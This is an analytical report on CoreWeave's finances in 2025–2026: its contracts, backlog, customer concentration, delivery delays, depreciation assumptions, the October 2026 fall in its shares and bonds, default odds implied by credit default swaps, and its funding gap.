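CoreWeave's lenders are relying on customers who have signed multi-year contracts for computing power. CoreWeave says such contracts produced 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The other 2% came from customers who rent chips as they need them.

Most of the large commitments are take-or-pay contracts. The customer reserves a set amount of capacity for a set term and owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips, so it bears the risk of having ordered too many. CoreWeave still bears the risk of getting the chips running.

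### What one contract earns

Finance chief Nitin Agrawal told analysts on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a typical contract lasts five years and repays the whole loan on its chips, with cash left over. Suppose CoreWeave buys $1 billion of chips and servers for a contract like that. It borrows $900 million at 8%, puts in $100 million of its own and repays a fifth of the loan each year. The customer pays $400 million a year, and running costs take 35% of that. The table shows the result in millions of dollars.

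| | First year | Fifth year | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's payments | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Running costs | 140 | 140 | 700 |
| Interest | 72 | 14 | 216 |
| Loan repayments | 180 | 180 | 900 |
| Left for CoreWeave | 8 | 66 | 184 |

After recovering its own $100 million, CoreWeave has made $84 million, a return of about 18% a year. It also owns five-year-old chips with no debt on them.

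If running costs took 41% of revenue, as they did across the company in the second quarter, CoreWeave would get back only $64 million of its $100 million and would be $16 million short in the first year. Running costs should take a smaller share of a single contract's revenue, because the company-wide figure includes head office and sites that are still starting up, but CoreWeave doesn't publish costs by contract.

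Higher prices raise profit just as quickly. Intrator expected margins on contracts signed in the second quarter to be 5 to 10 percentage points higher than on other recent contracts. On $2 billion of payments, 5 points would add $100 million in profit, more than the entire profit in the example.

### Remaining performance obligations and backlog

CoreWeave reports two totals for future revenue. Remaining performance obligations (RPO), the accounting-standard measure, is the price of contracted work that CoreWeave hasn't delivered, minus the credits it expects to give for outages, late delivery and reserved capacity that it has the right to resell. Backlog, the company's own measure, is RPO plus other amounts that it estimates it will earn under signed contracts, subject to delivery (CoreWeave (2025)).

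CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations (RPO) were $103.7 billion at the end of June 2026, and its backlog was about $104 billion. By the end of September, backlog had reached $132.5 billion, according to Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents* (2026). Because the two measures were almost equal in June, nearly all of the difference between June's RPO and September's backlog must come from new business in those three months. CoreWeave also earned $3.7 billion of revenue in that quarter, so it must have added about $32 billion of commitments. More than $25 billion of that came in the quarter's first weeks.

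Edwards reported that 41% of the June RPO, or about $42.5 billion, was due "through 2028." This most likely means the 24 months to June 2028, because CoreWeave's March report gave the equivalent share for the 24 months to March 2028. In March, CoreWeave expected another 39% of its RPO in the two years after March 2028 and the remaining 25% in the three years after that.

Agrawal said that more than half of the June backlog came from contracts on which CoreWeave had started delivering, and he expected that share to pass two-thirds by the end of the year. A contract can count toward the share once its first chips are running, even if CoreWeave has yet to buy most of the others.

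### The main customers

Microsoft has been CoreWeave's largest customer, accounting for 67% of its revenue in 2025 according to the financial newsletter vesperosint in *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*. The total value of Microsoft's contracts with CoreWeave is not public. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, estimated that Microsoft had committed about $60 billion to neoclouds, but that figure includes commitments to CoreWeave's rivals Nebius and Nscale.

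Meta signed contracts for $14.2 billion in September 2025 and $21 billion in April 2026, the second running to December 2032. Together they equal about a third of the June backlog. OpenAI's contracts come to about $22.4 billion. Zacks gave that figure in a sentence that also mentioned Meta, but it probably covers only OpenAI, because the values of Meta's contracts are known separately and Kindig's totals leave about the same amount for OpenAI.

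Anthropic's contract, also from April 2026, is reportedly worth $6.8 billion. That number comes from a single outlet, and CoreWeave declined to confirm it.

CoreWeave now depends less on any one customer. Its largest provided 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 45% a year later, when the second largest provided 20%. In the second quarter of 2026, three customers together provided 72%. Revenue is still very concentrated, and the change partly reflects a shift from Microsoft to companies with weaker credit.

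Kindig suggested that Microsoft and Meta rent data centers partly because of how renting affects their accounts. Analysts expected Meta to generate $136 billion of cash from operations in 2026, and Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on property and equipment. If it built the rented data centers itself, that spending would rise at once. A contract with CoreWeave spreads the cost over years as an operating expense. This is a sound reason to sign a contract, but it could weaken once Meta has more cash to spare, and Meta might then not renew.

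### Evan Schlossman's case for the contracts

Evan Schlossman argued in October 2026 that the contracts enable CoreWeave to repay its debts. He is a principal at Neostellar Capital, a listed venture fund that bought $25 million of CoreWeave stock in 2024 and sold 40% of it in the second quarter of 2025 for a gain of $15 million. The fund still owns the rest, so he has an interest in persuading others.

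Edwards asked how a company that loses money could repay $52 billion of debt and lease commitments. Schlossman answered that remaining performance obligations (RPO) include only contracts that customers can't cancel, and that those customers have very strong credit. Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, and it has few legal ways out of a take-or-pay contract.

The amounts partly support him. If 59% of the June RPO were left after running costs, as in the second quarter, the contracts would provide about $61 billion. Those costs already include data center rent, so the fair comparison is with the $35 billion of debt in June. The $61 billion would cover that debt and leave money for interest.

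However, CoreWeave has to buy many more chips, largely with new loans, to collect the $61 billion. Each dollar of debt had about $3.90 of contracted revenue behind it in March, $3.00 in June and $2.80 in September. Such a drop is natural when a company borrows to fill existing orders. But Schlossman in effect divided today's contracts by today's debt, which leaves out the borrowing still to come.

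His argument also concerns the customers' ability and duty to pay, and CoreWeave has to perform first.

### Late delivery

Late delivery has already lowered CoreWeave's expected revenue. In February 2025, Core Scientific, which was building a data center for it in Denton, Texas, began to warn of delays, according to vesperosint. Rain and wind that summer delayed concrete pouring by about 60 days. CoreWeave told investors about the delays on November 10, when it cut its revenue forecast for the year. It also cut planned capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, because it couldn't install chips in unfinished buildings.

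Fortune reported that the customer accepted a later schedule and the contract kept its full value. Revenue for 2025 was $5.13 billion, near the top of the reduced range. The delay damaged investors' trust more than it damaged revenue. Intrator first said the problem affected one data center, then clarified that one provider was behind schedule at several sites. The stock fell 34% between November 10 and December 16, cutting the company's value by about $14 billion.

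CoreWeave also needed help from its lenders. On December 31, 2025, the lenders on one of its chip loans, DDTL 3.0, postponed until October 2027 a test of whether its income covered the loan payments. They also lowered the minimum cash the borrower had to hold to $100 million for two months, and until October 28, 2026, they let CoreWeave fix any failed test by putting in new equity. Vesperosint took this as an admission that CoreWeave could not have passed the original tests. The timing makes that plausible, but lenders who expected to lose money would probably not have agreed to wait almost two years for the next test.

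In the example above, each month's delay before the first payment would cost CoreWeave $6 million in interest. A six-month delay would reduce the $84 million profit to $48 million, even if the customer still paid for five full years. If the contract's end date stayed fixed, CoreWeave would also lose six months of payments, worth $130 million after running costs, leaving it with a loss of $82 million. The contract terms that decide who bears the cost of a delay are mostly confidential.

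Deliveries have gone much better in 2026. CoreWeave switched on almost 500 megawatts in the second quarter, more than 300 of them in June, and revenue in the third quarter beat the top of its forecast. An analyst asked in August about local moratoriums on data centers, and Intrator replied that they would change where companies build but did not affect CoreWeave's forecasts.

### Termination rights and force majeure

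A contract that a customer can't cancel at will may still end early. The agreement behind Meta's 2025 contract lets either side terminate for cause, which usually means after the other has seriously broken its terms. It contains no disclosed right to cancel at will. The $21 billion expansion in 2026 is a new order under an existing master agreement, so similar rules probably apply, but outsiders can't check because CoreWeave didn't publish the order form.

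In early 2025, CoreWeave reclassified a $230 million customer deposit as debt because the customer had gained the right to terminate its contract, Cape Fear Advisors found. In the first quarter of 2026, the company moved another $1.3 billion from deferred revenue (money received for work not yet done) into a category called customer liabilities, which it didn't define. Cape Fear Advisors said contract terms might have changed again, but there could be other reasons for the move.

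Schlossman acknowledged that force majeure is another way out of a contract. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its obligations when an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from meeting them. In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to Blue Owl, the developer of a huge data center in New Mexico due to open in 2028. Oracle worried that the site would not be ready in time. Edwards took the notice as a sign that customers might be able to leave their contracts if conditions became unfavorable to them.

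That goes further than the facts. Oracle's stated concern was a late building, not a wish for less computing power, and sending a notice is not the same as ending a contract. Courts also rarely accept a fall in demand or prices as force majeure. The notice is more relevant to CoreWeave as a warning about construction, because a late building could leave it in dispute with both its landlord and its customer.

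### Customers that may be unable to pay

Schlossman's description of the customers as extremely creditworthy fits Microsoft and Meta much better than OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts equal about a fifth of the June backlog, or somewhat less after deducting what CoreWeave has already delivered. S&P worries that Oracle's reliance on OpenAI could leave it stuck with data center leases it can't exit. The same worry applies to CoreWeave, which has a weaker balance sheet than Oracle.

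In August 2026, according to Agrawal, several customers wanted each chip that CoreWeave brought online. If OpenAI had failed that month because of its own mistakes, CoreWeave could probably have rented the chips to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. Finding another customer would be much harder in a general slump.

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

Critics call CoreWeave's dealings with Nvidia circular finance. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and has bought about $2.25 billion of CoreWeave's stock, at the listing and in January 2026. By August, Nvidia owned close to 13% of the company, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's equity investment makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow. CoreWeave spends most of the borrowed money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports those purchases as revenue.

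Nvidia is a potential customer too. Under an order form dated September 9, 2025, it must buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The order has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032.

Sales financed by the seller can make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia financed CoreWeave's purchase of chips that no one else wanted and promised to rent them, Nvidia would in effect be paying for its own sales.

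Nvidia has provided only a small part of CoreWeave's funding. Its $2.25 billion of equity is about 6% of the $35 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave expected in August to spend on capital projects in 2026. Vesperosint argued that each dollar from Nvidia "unlocked" about $15 of spending, but this is only a ratio of the two amounts and doesn't show that one led to the other. Lenders on the largest chip loan relied on Meta's contracts, and Meta is paying with its own money. Kindig pointed out that Nvidia has an ordinary commercial motive, since it gains large customers that may buy chips for years if they survive.

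Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity protects CoreWeave less than Vesperosint suggested in claiming that the company "cannot fail without NVIDIA explicitly allowing it." The promise covers $6.3 billion over more than six and a half years, which is a little under $1 billion a year, or 6% to 7% of CoreWeave's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's purchases would make up for the loss of one medium-sized customer, but not of Microsoft or Meta. Nvidia could easily afford them, with $119 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months before Kindig's article.

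A more serious problem is that a slump would reduce Nvidia's own sales just as CoreWeave needed Nvidia to buy its spare capacity and perhaps new shares.

### How long the chips will earn money

CoreWeave spreads the cost of its computing equipment evenly over six years. In January 2023, it extended that period from five years, according to the annual report that Cape Fear Advisors cited. Vesperosint gave the earlier period as four years, but the annual report is the better source.

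Microsoft and Google also assume a useful life of six years for servers, while Nebius assumes four. Citing faster development of AI technology, Amazon went back from six years to five in January 2025, which reduced its operating income for that year by $700 million. The investor Michael Burry has put the useful life of AI chips at two to three years.

In March 2026, CoreWeave had $26.6 billion of equipment on the six-year schedule. The table shows estimates of its first-quarter loss, in millions of dollars, under shorter equipment lives. The estimates assume that all the equipment was in use throughout the quarter and that a larger loss wouldn't reduce the company's tax.

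| Assumed life | Depreciation in the quarter | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 1,109 | 740 |
| Five years | 1,331 | 962 |
| Four years | 1,664 | 1,295 |
| Three years | 2,219 | 1,850 |

A shorter depreciation schedule would not have changed adjusted EBITDA, so vesperosint was wrong to say that the longer one inflates it. The schedule is a forecast of how long the equipment will bring in money. If that forecast is too long, CoreWeave will have to replace chips sooner than it assumed when calculating its profits.

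#### Rental prices of older chips

A chip's useful life ends when customers will no longer pay enough to cover its power, space and staff. In the example, running costs are $140 million a year and rent is $400 million, so the chips would stop being worth running once their rent fell by about two-thirds.

Prices have fallen that far before. Renting an H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, cost $8 to $10 an hour in late 2023 and $2 to $3 by April 2026, according to vesperosint. Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June 2025. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the next generation, Blackwell, shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away."

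By the summer of 2026, CoreWeave was almost sold out of older chips, and it raised prices by about 25% in July. It signed a contract running into 2029 for A100 chips, a model from 2020, at what Agrawal called an attractive price. Huang's prediction was clearly wrong for 2026, and the A100 contract is strong evidence that some customers will use chips for longer than six years.

But CoreWeave's executives described the recovery in different ways. Intrator said that older chips were renting at or above their prices of "years ago," while Agrawal compared them with prices "about a year ago." Agrawal's version is easier to believe, because H100 rents would have had to triple between April and August to return to their 2023 level. He also said that very few of the company's chips had contracts coming up for renewal, so CoreWeave has tested the new prices on only a small part of its fleet.

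Used H100s sold for $12,000 to $22,000, according to Vesperosint. Most of that range is above the chips' book value after three years, which is $12,500 to $15,000 for a chip that cost $25,000 to $30,000. Vesperosint nevertheless concluded that they were worth no more than their value in CoreWeave's accounts. Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation could put pressure on H100 rents. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that they would have to fall to $0.98 an hour to match Rubin's cost for the same output, but while computing power is scarce, customers will pay more than that to avoid waiting.

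CoreWeave also depends more than it used to on renting out chips again after their first contract ends. Agrawal said the business did not rely on this, which is true of the five-year example. But the company has begun to sign two- and three-year contracts, at higher prices, because many ordinary businesses won't commit for longer. If the customer in the example left after three years, CoreWeave would still owe $360 million on the chips.

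#### Whether six years is enough

In the most pessimistic calculation, by Cape Fear Advisors, each dollar of working equipment earned 12.8 cents at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, after running costs including stock pay. Over six years that adds up to 77 cents, less than the equipment cost, even before interest. With interest at 9.1% on the full dollar throughout, the equipment would take about 27 years to pay for itself.

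The 27-year result depends on assuming that CoreWeave repays no principal until the end, although it repays its chip loans in installments. Cape Fear Advisors calculated about 14 years assuming gradual repayment. Adding back stock pay, which uses no cash, and dividing by the average amount of equipment during the quarter lowered that to about nine years.

Results have improved since then. The calculation that gave nine years can be repeated for the third quarter by assuming adjusted EBITDA of $2.15 billion, capital spending in the middle of the company's forecast, and the same $11.9 billion of unfinished equipment as in June. On these estimates, each dollar of working equipment produces about 19 cents a year, and the payback time falls to between seven and eight years. That is still longer than the six-year schedule for chips, although some of the equipment, such as power and cooling systems,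 should last up to twelve. To repay its lenders within six years at the same interest rate, CoreWeave would need about 22 cents a year from each dollar.

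## The fall in CoreWeave's shares and bonds in October 2026

CoreWeave's shares lost a quarter of their value in the five trading days to October 16, 2026, and its bonds fell to prices that usually mean investors fear a default. The company had published no new figures on its revenue or losses since August.

### The share price before October

CoreWeave's shares peaked at about $184 in June 2025, less than three months after listing at $40. In mid-October 2025 they still traded at roughly $142, judging by the 56.69% loss Ehsan reported for the following year. They dropped that autumn when data centers opened late, and by early March 2026 they were near $76. They recovered to almost $115 in late April and reached their high for the year in May. But Intrator sold shares at $65 to $69 on July 28, and at about $89 two weeks later.

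At the end of September the share price was about $87, based on the fund holdings listed in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026), so the stock had already lost more than half of its peak value. Its low close on October 16 was only 6% to 11% below what Intrator had received per share in July. But in October the bonds fell sharply too, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record.

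### October 8 to October 16

By early afternoon on October 8, shares in CoreWeave were down 7%, its rival Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while those of cloud software companies hardly moved. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributed the difference to how the companies had paid for their expansion. The table covers the days that followed.

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Other events |
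|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, October 9 | $82.08 | — | — |
| Tuesday, October 13 | At most $82.43 | — | Chamath Palihapitiya posts a chart of CoreWeave's bond yield |
| Wednesday, October 14 | Below $69.69 | −15.46% | Gartner publishes a forecast on neoclouds |
| Thursday, October 15 | $69.69 | Small gain | Morningstar publishes two notes on neocloud debt |
| Friday, October 16 | $61.39 | −11.91% | The total for the founders' sales comes out |

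The limits for Tuesday and Wednesday are estimates. *CoreWeave investor explains* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the stock recovered a little on Thursday, so it must have closed below $69.69 on Wednesday. It fell 15.46% that day, so it closed no higher than $82.43 on Tuesday.

Ehsan dated the founders' $3.3 billion total to Friday, October 16. Chinese news sites valued the shares at Thursday's closing price, so the total may have appeared on Thursday evening. Either way, the largest one-day fall in the shares came before the total appeared. The shares lost $20.69 over the week, including $12.39 (60%) by Thursday's close.

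The total could have contributed to Friday's fall, but probably not by much. Investors had known since June that insiders had sold more than $2.3 billion of stock, and each later sale appeared in a public filing within two business days. Nebius also fell heavily that Friday, though share sales by CoreWeave's founders gave investors no reason to sell it. The two companies were the worst performers in the Nasdaq-100 that day.

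CoreWeave's debt made the fall in its shares larger. At the second quarter's average share count, the company's market value fell by $11.4 billion over the week, from $45.2 billion to $33.8 billion. The shares and about $47 billion of debt, counted at face value, were together worth roughly $92 billion at the start of the week. The loss was about 12% of that total but 25% of the value of the shares, because debt made up about half of the total.

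### The yield on the bonds

News reports that week gave different yields for CoreWeave's bonds, partly because they referred to different bonds. Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, posted a chart of a $1.25 billion issue whose yield had briefly passed 15% (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). The size matches the 9.625% notes due in July 2032. Two days later, the yield on the notes issued in April and due in 2031 rose above 16% (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount*). By November 6, the 2032 notes also yielded more than 16% (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*).

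A yield of that size corresponds to a price of about 76 cents on the dollar. Suppose an investor paid $76 in mid-October for notes with a face value of $100. The investor would receive $9.625 of interest a year, which is 12.7% of the purchase price. If CoreWeave repaid the notes in full in July 2032, about 5.75 years later, the investor would also gain $24, or $4.17 a year. A common shortcut divides the yearly total by the average of the purchase price and the final repayment:

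yield ≈ (9.625 + 4.17) ÷ ((76 + 100) ÷ 2) = 13.8 ÷ 88 = 15.7%

Discounting each half-yearly payment separately gives a more exact answer of about 16.2%.

Investors who bought the notes at face value in June would have lost 24% of their principal on paper, or $300 million across the issue. If CoreWeave borrowed another $1 billion at 16%, it would pay $160 million a year in interest, $64 million more than at June's rate.

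CoreWeave could not build much on those terms. By the estimates used for the payback calculation, each dollar of working equipment earned money at an annual rate of about 19 cents after running costs in the third quarter. Interest would take 16 cents of that, leaving only 3 cents a year to repay each dollar borrowed.

### Default odds from credit default swaps

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its yearly price, called the spread, is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. CoreWeave's five-year spread peaked above 1,140 basis points that week and then eased to about 1,038, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026), an explainer based on CNBC's reporting. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that a spread of 1,000 basis points or more is generally a sign of distress.

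At a spread of 1,117 basis points, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt costs $1.117 million a year. After a default, creditors usually recover part of what they are owed. Traders conventionally assume 40%, in which case the seller of the insurance would pay the other 60%, or $6 million. The seller breaks even if the yearly premium equals the chance of default in a year multiplied by that payment:

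yearly chance of default = 11.17% ÷ 60% = 18.6%

CoreWeave would then have an 81.4% chance of avoiding default in any one year. Its chance of avoiding default for five years would be 0.814 to the fifth power, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of default. Because buyers pay every quarter and stop after a default, the estimate should be slightly lower, at about 61%.

BNN Bloomberg reported odds of nearly 63%, between those two results. But it gave the spread as around 1,000 basis points, which implies only 57% to 60% at the same recovery rate. Its 63% probably came from a higher spread or a different recovery rate. The odds had been about 30% a year earlier, equivalent to a spread of a little over 400 basis points.

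If creditors were assumed to recover only 20%, a spread of 1,117 basis points would imply a 53% chance of default over five years instead of 64%, because the seller of default protection would lose more in each default. A low recovery is plausible for CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders, since the chip lenders have first claim on most of the equipment.

Even with the right recovery rate, odds calculated this way overstate how often companies with such spreads default. The calculation assumes that sellers only want to break even, but they also expect to be paid for taking the risk, because CoreWeave would be most likely to default in a general AI slump, when their other investments would be losing money too. Nobody can observe how much of the 11.17% is compensation of this kind, but if it were 5 percentage points, for example, the remaining 6.17 would imply a five-year default chance of about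 42%.

Heavy demand for default protection can also raise the spread. Dimauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reported that investors were buying protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. Some may already have owned the companies' debt and wanted to limit their losses, without believing a default was likely. The spread is therefore more useful for tracking changes in investors' fears than for predicting a default.

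### Possible causes of the fall

Rising interest rates explain only a small part of the fall in CoreWeave's bonds. The average yield on junk bonds, those rated below investment grade, was 8.41% on October 14, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The yield on CoreWeave's 2032 notes had risen by more than 5 percentage points since June. Even a full-point rise in the average over that time would account for less than a fifth of this increase. Investors were also expecting AI companies to borrow heavily, so some of the rise in the average may have come from worries about AI debt.

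Doubts about AI spending also affected other companies. The biggest US technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and the cost was straining cash flow even at Alphabet. In the days around CoreWeave's fall, the companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks, lost more than $1.6 trillion in market value. On October 14, Dell fell 11.3% and the chipmaker AMD fell 5.7%. Both sell to neoclouds, so they would lose orders if lenders stopped financing purchases. Chip stocks were also falling for broader reasons, although Deutscher treated the chart of CoreWeave's bond yield as the cause of these declines.

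Gartner, a research firm, forecast on October 14 that 80% of neocloud providers would cease independent operations by 2030 because their revenue would not cover their costs. The forecast is less bad for CoreWeave than it sounds, because it includes companies bought by competitors, whose shareholders may do well from the sale. The 80% is also a share of the number of companies, many of which are far smaller than CoreWeave. The forecast may have added to the selling that day, but the bond yield had already passed 15% the day before.

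Palihapitiya's post is a more plausible trigger for the fall in the shares. He asked, "Is the AI buildout creating a private credit bubble?" Elon Musk, whose company operates X, replied "Yikes." The shares had barely moved, if at all, between Friday's close and Tuesday's, and they plunged the day after a large audience saw the post's chart of rising yields. Many shareholders may not have been watching the bond market until then. The post could not have caused the rise in yields that it showed, and it can hardly explain why the shares were much lower six weeks later.

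People were looking at CoreWeave's bonds in particular because of the company's own debt. Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute described its balance sheet as "relatively bad" compared with those of other neoclouds. In an interview published by the Financial Times on October 14, McBee said he wanted to borrow more, from insurance companies, whose access to capital he called "unlimited." This probably did not reassure investors who already thought CoreWeave owed too much.

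Morningstar analyst Luke Yang wrote in August that CoreWeave's fundamentals were improving. On October 15 he published a report on investors' concern about its leverage and, with Javier Correonero, a note on whether credit markets could finance the AI buildout. Morningstar still praised CoreWeave's service and close ties to Nvidia, but was now concerned about financing. Both pieces came out the day after the largest fall, so they can't have caused it.

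Intrator told employees in a memo that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally." Like Schlossman, he said the backlog more than covered the company's debts, but that comparison leaves out the new loans CoreWeave needs to fulfill the backlog. A lender who thinks other lenders may pull back has good reason to demand a higher yield, even if every customer intends to pay. But if enough lenders do so, CoreWeave will find it harder to deliver on its contracts, and the lenders' fears could help cause a default.

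### Comparison with other AI companies

Comparing CoreWeave with Nebius helps separate industry-wide problems from CoreWeave's own. The table shows four bad days with comparable figures for both companies. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) gives the October 30 falls, and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* gives those on December 4.

| Date | CoreWeave | Nebius | Oracle |
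|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, early afternoon | −7% | −6% | −5% |
| October 14, close | −15.5% | — | −8.8% |
| October 30, midday | −11% | −9% | — |
| December 4, close | −12.2% | −11.5% | −9.5% |

On the three days with figures for both neoclouds, Nebius fell more than four-fifths as much as CoreWeave. Most of CoreWeave's losses on those days therefore came from something that affected both companies. The sell-off on October 30 followed signals from Microsoft and Alphabet about future spending, and it also hit software companies, including Cloudflare and Snowflake.

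The fall on October 14 looks more specific to CoreWeave. Its shares fell 15.5%, while DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, which Deutscher grouped with the neoclouds, each fell by more than 10%. If those three are a fair guide to the industry, up to about a third of CoreWeave's fall was specific to the company. The proportion could be higher, because bad news about CoreWeave's bonds also gave investors a reason to sell the others.

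Nebius has some of the same practical problems. Its revenue grew by 571%, Prior reported in November, but it cut its forecast for 2026 after delays at its partners. CoreWeave had cut its forecast a year earlier for a similar reason.

### How the trouble could spread to landlords

Some of CoreWeave's landlords issued junk-rated bonds to build its data centers and rely on its rent to pay their bondholders. CoreWeave's lease liabilities doubled to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

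Suppose a landlord sells $1 billion of bonds at 9% to build a data center for CoreWeave. It receives $150 million of rent a year and spends $20 million on the building, which leaves $130 million to cover $90 million of interest. If CoreWeave left and a new tenant paid 30% less, the landlord would have only $85 million after costs, $5 million less than it needed for interest. It would also collect no rent while it looked for the new tenant.

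The landlord's bonds could lose value long before CoreWeave missed a payment. Investors who think CoreWeave is more likely to default will want a higher yield from companies that depend on its rent. The landlord would then pay more to borrow for its next building, and might ask for higher rent or not build at all. CoreWeave can't earn money from chips without buildings to put them in, so its landlords' financing problems would delay its revenue.

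In a US bankruptcy, CoreWeave could reject leases it no longer wanted. The law limits a landlord's claim for lost future rent to at most three years' worth, even if the lease had ten years left. The landlord would seek payment of that claim alongside many other unsecured creditors.

Landlords have some protection. Under CoreWeave's largest chip loan, the subsidiary that borrowed the money pays rent before it pays the lenders, so a landlord could keep receiving rent even if the parent company missed a bond payment. Lenders who took over the chips would need somewhere to run them. A finished data center with a power supply is also valuable to other tenants while computing capacity is scarce. Applied Digital, which moved two leases to that subsidiary, is less exposed than a landlord whose only tenant is the parent company.

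Losses could also affect lenders with no connection to CoreWeave's buildings. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying widely traded bonds, have become important in financing AI infrastructure. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that called the fall in CoreWeave's bonds one of the clearest market tests of that lending so far. By early November, the cost of insuring against default was rising from low levels even for the strongest technology companies. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's.

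### Prices up to early December

The shares did not recover after October 16, slipping another 0.4% on October 19 while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.1%. They gained 18% after the third-quarter results of November 10, but the bond market was less encouraging, according to Scott (2026, *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%*). Soon after trading opened on November 12, the shares were at $50.75, down 16.8% on the day, a fall large enough to cancel the whole gain (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75*).

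The CDS spread reached a new record of 1,314 basis points on November 25. Prior equated this with a 68% chance of default within five years. That figure matches the quarterly version of the calculation and overstates the real odds for the same reasons. The 2031 notes yielded about 18%, equivalent to a price of roughly 74 cents on the dollar. At about the same time, the shares closed at $44.15, about 10% above the listing price.

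Lenders still trusted Meta's payments much more than CoreWeave's general credit. Banks planned to offer a new $4.5 billion loan, backed by a Meta contract, at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, at least 10.5 percentage points below the yield on the 2031 notes. The gap between March's Meta-backed loan and June's unsecured dollar notes had been only about 3.7 points.

Prior wrote that several well-known investors had added to their holdings despite the warnings from credit markets. Cathie Wood's ARK Invest increased its stake by 58% to 4.21 million shares, and George Soros's fund more than doubled its stake, though it also held options that would gain if the price fell. But they bought in the third quarter, before the October fall, so these purchases don't show how they reacted to it. The next filings on their holdings are due in mid-February 2027. Analysts' price targets are not much help either, because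 they ranged from $39 to $268 in late November, with an average of $114.45.

The shares recovered to as high as $56.93 in early December, then fell 12.23% on December 4 (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's contracts were equal to about a fifth of CoreWeave's June backlog. The technology analyst Luke Lango thought demand was probably shifting between AI companies rather than collapsing, since Anthropic, another CoreWeave customer, was still growing. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, put the shares 16% below their recent high, at about $48. That was 42% below their October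 9 price.

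## How CoreWeave plans to pay for its expansion

CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026, almost three times its revenue for the year. In November, it raised the bottom of that range from $35 billion. Customers' regular payments cover little of this spending, so the company needs money from lenders, suppliers and new shareholders, and increasingly from customers who pay in advance.

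### Cash flow and capital spending

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for property and equipment. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives CoreWeave's free cash flow for each quarter of 2026 so far, in millions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Paid for property and equipment | Free cash flow |
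|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | — | — | −4,711 |
| April to June | 679 | 6,422 | −5,743 |
| July to September | 1,975 | 9,441 | −7,466 |

The shortfall for the nine months was $17.9 billion. Operations brought in nearly three times as much cash in the third quarter as in the second, but customers' advance payments account for all of the third-quarter total. New advance payments exceeded the value of the prepaid service CoreWeave delivered by $2.1 billion.

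CoreWeave reported $14.5 billion of capital spending for the third quarter, above its forecast of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion, because it took some deliveries early. It paid only $9.4 billion in cash. The other $5 billion is probably equipment it had received but not yet paid for, some of it on credit from suppliers.

McBee has said that CoreWeave's cash flow would turn strongly positive at once if it stopped building. The third-quarter accounts allow a rough check. Unpaid customer bills rose by $1.7 billion, which would be unlikely if the company had stopped growing. Without either that increase or the advance payments, operations would have brought in about $1.6 billion, or $6.4 billion a year. Cash flow would therefore be positive, as McBee says, and chips not yet in service would add to it. But CoreWeave has to repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027.

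### The size of the gap

In October, analysts expected CoreWeave's free cash flow to be about −$25 billion in 2026, −$28 billion in 2027 and −$18 billion in 2028, according to forecasts from the data firm Visible Alpha reported by 卜 in *CoreWeave盯上保险业万亿美元资金池，但近15%的公司债收益率暴露融资隐忧*. The total shortfall of about $71 billion is close to the research firm Bernstein's estimate of a $76 billion funding gap.

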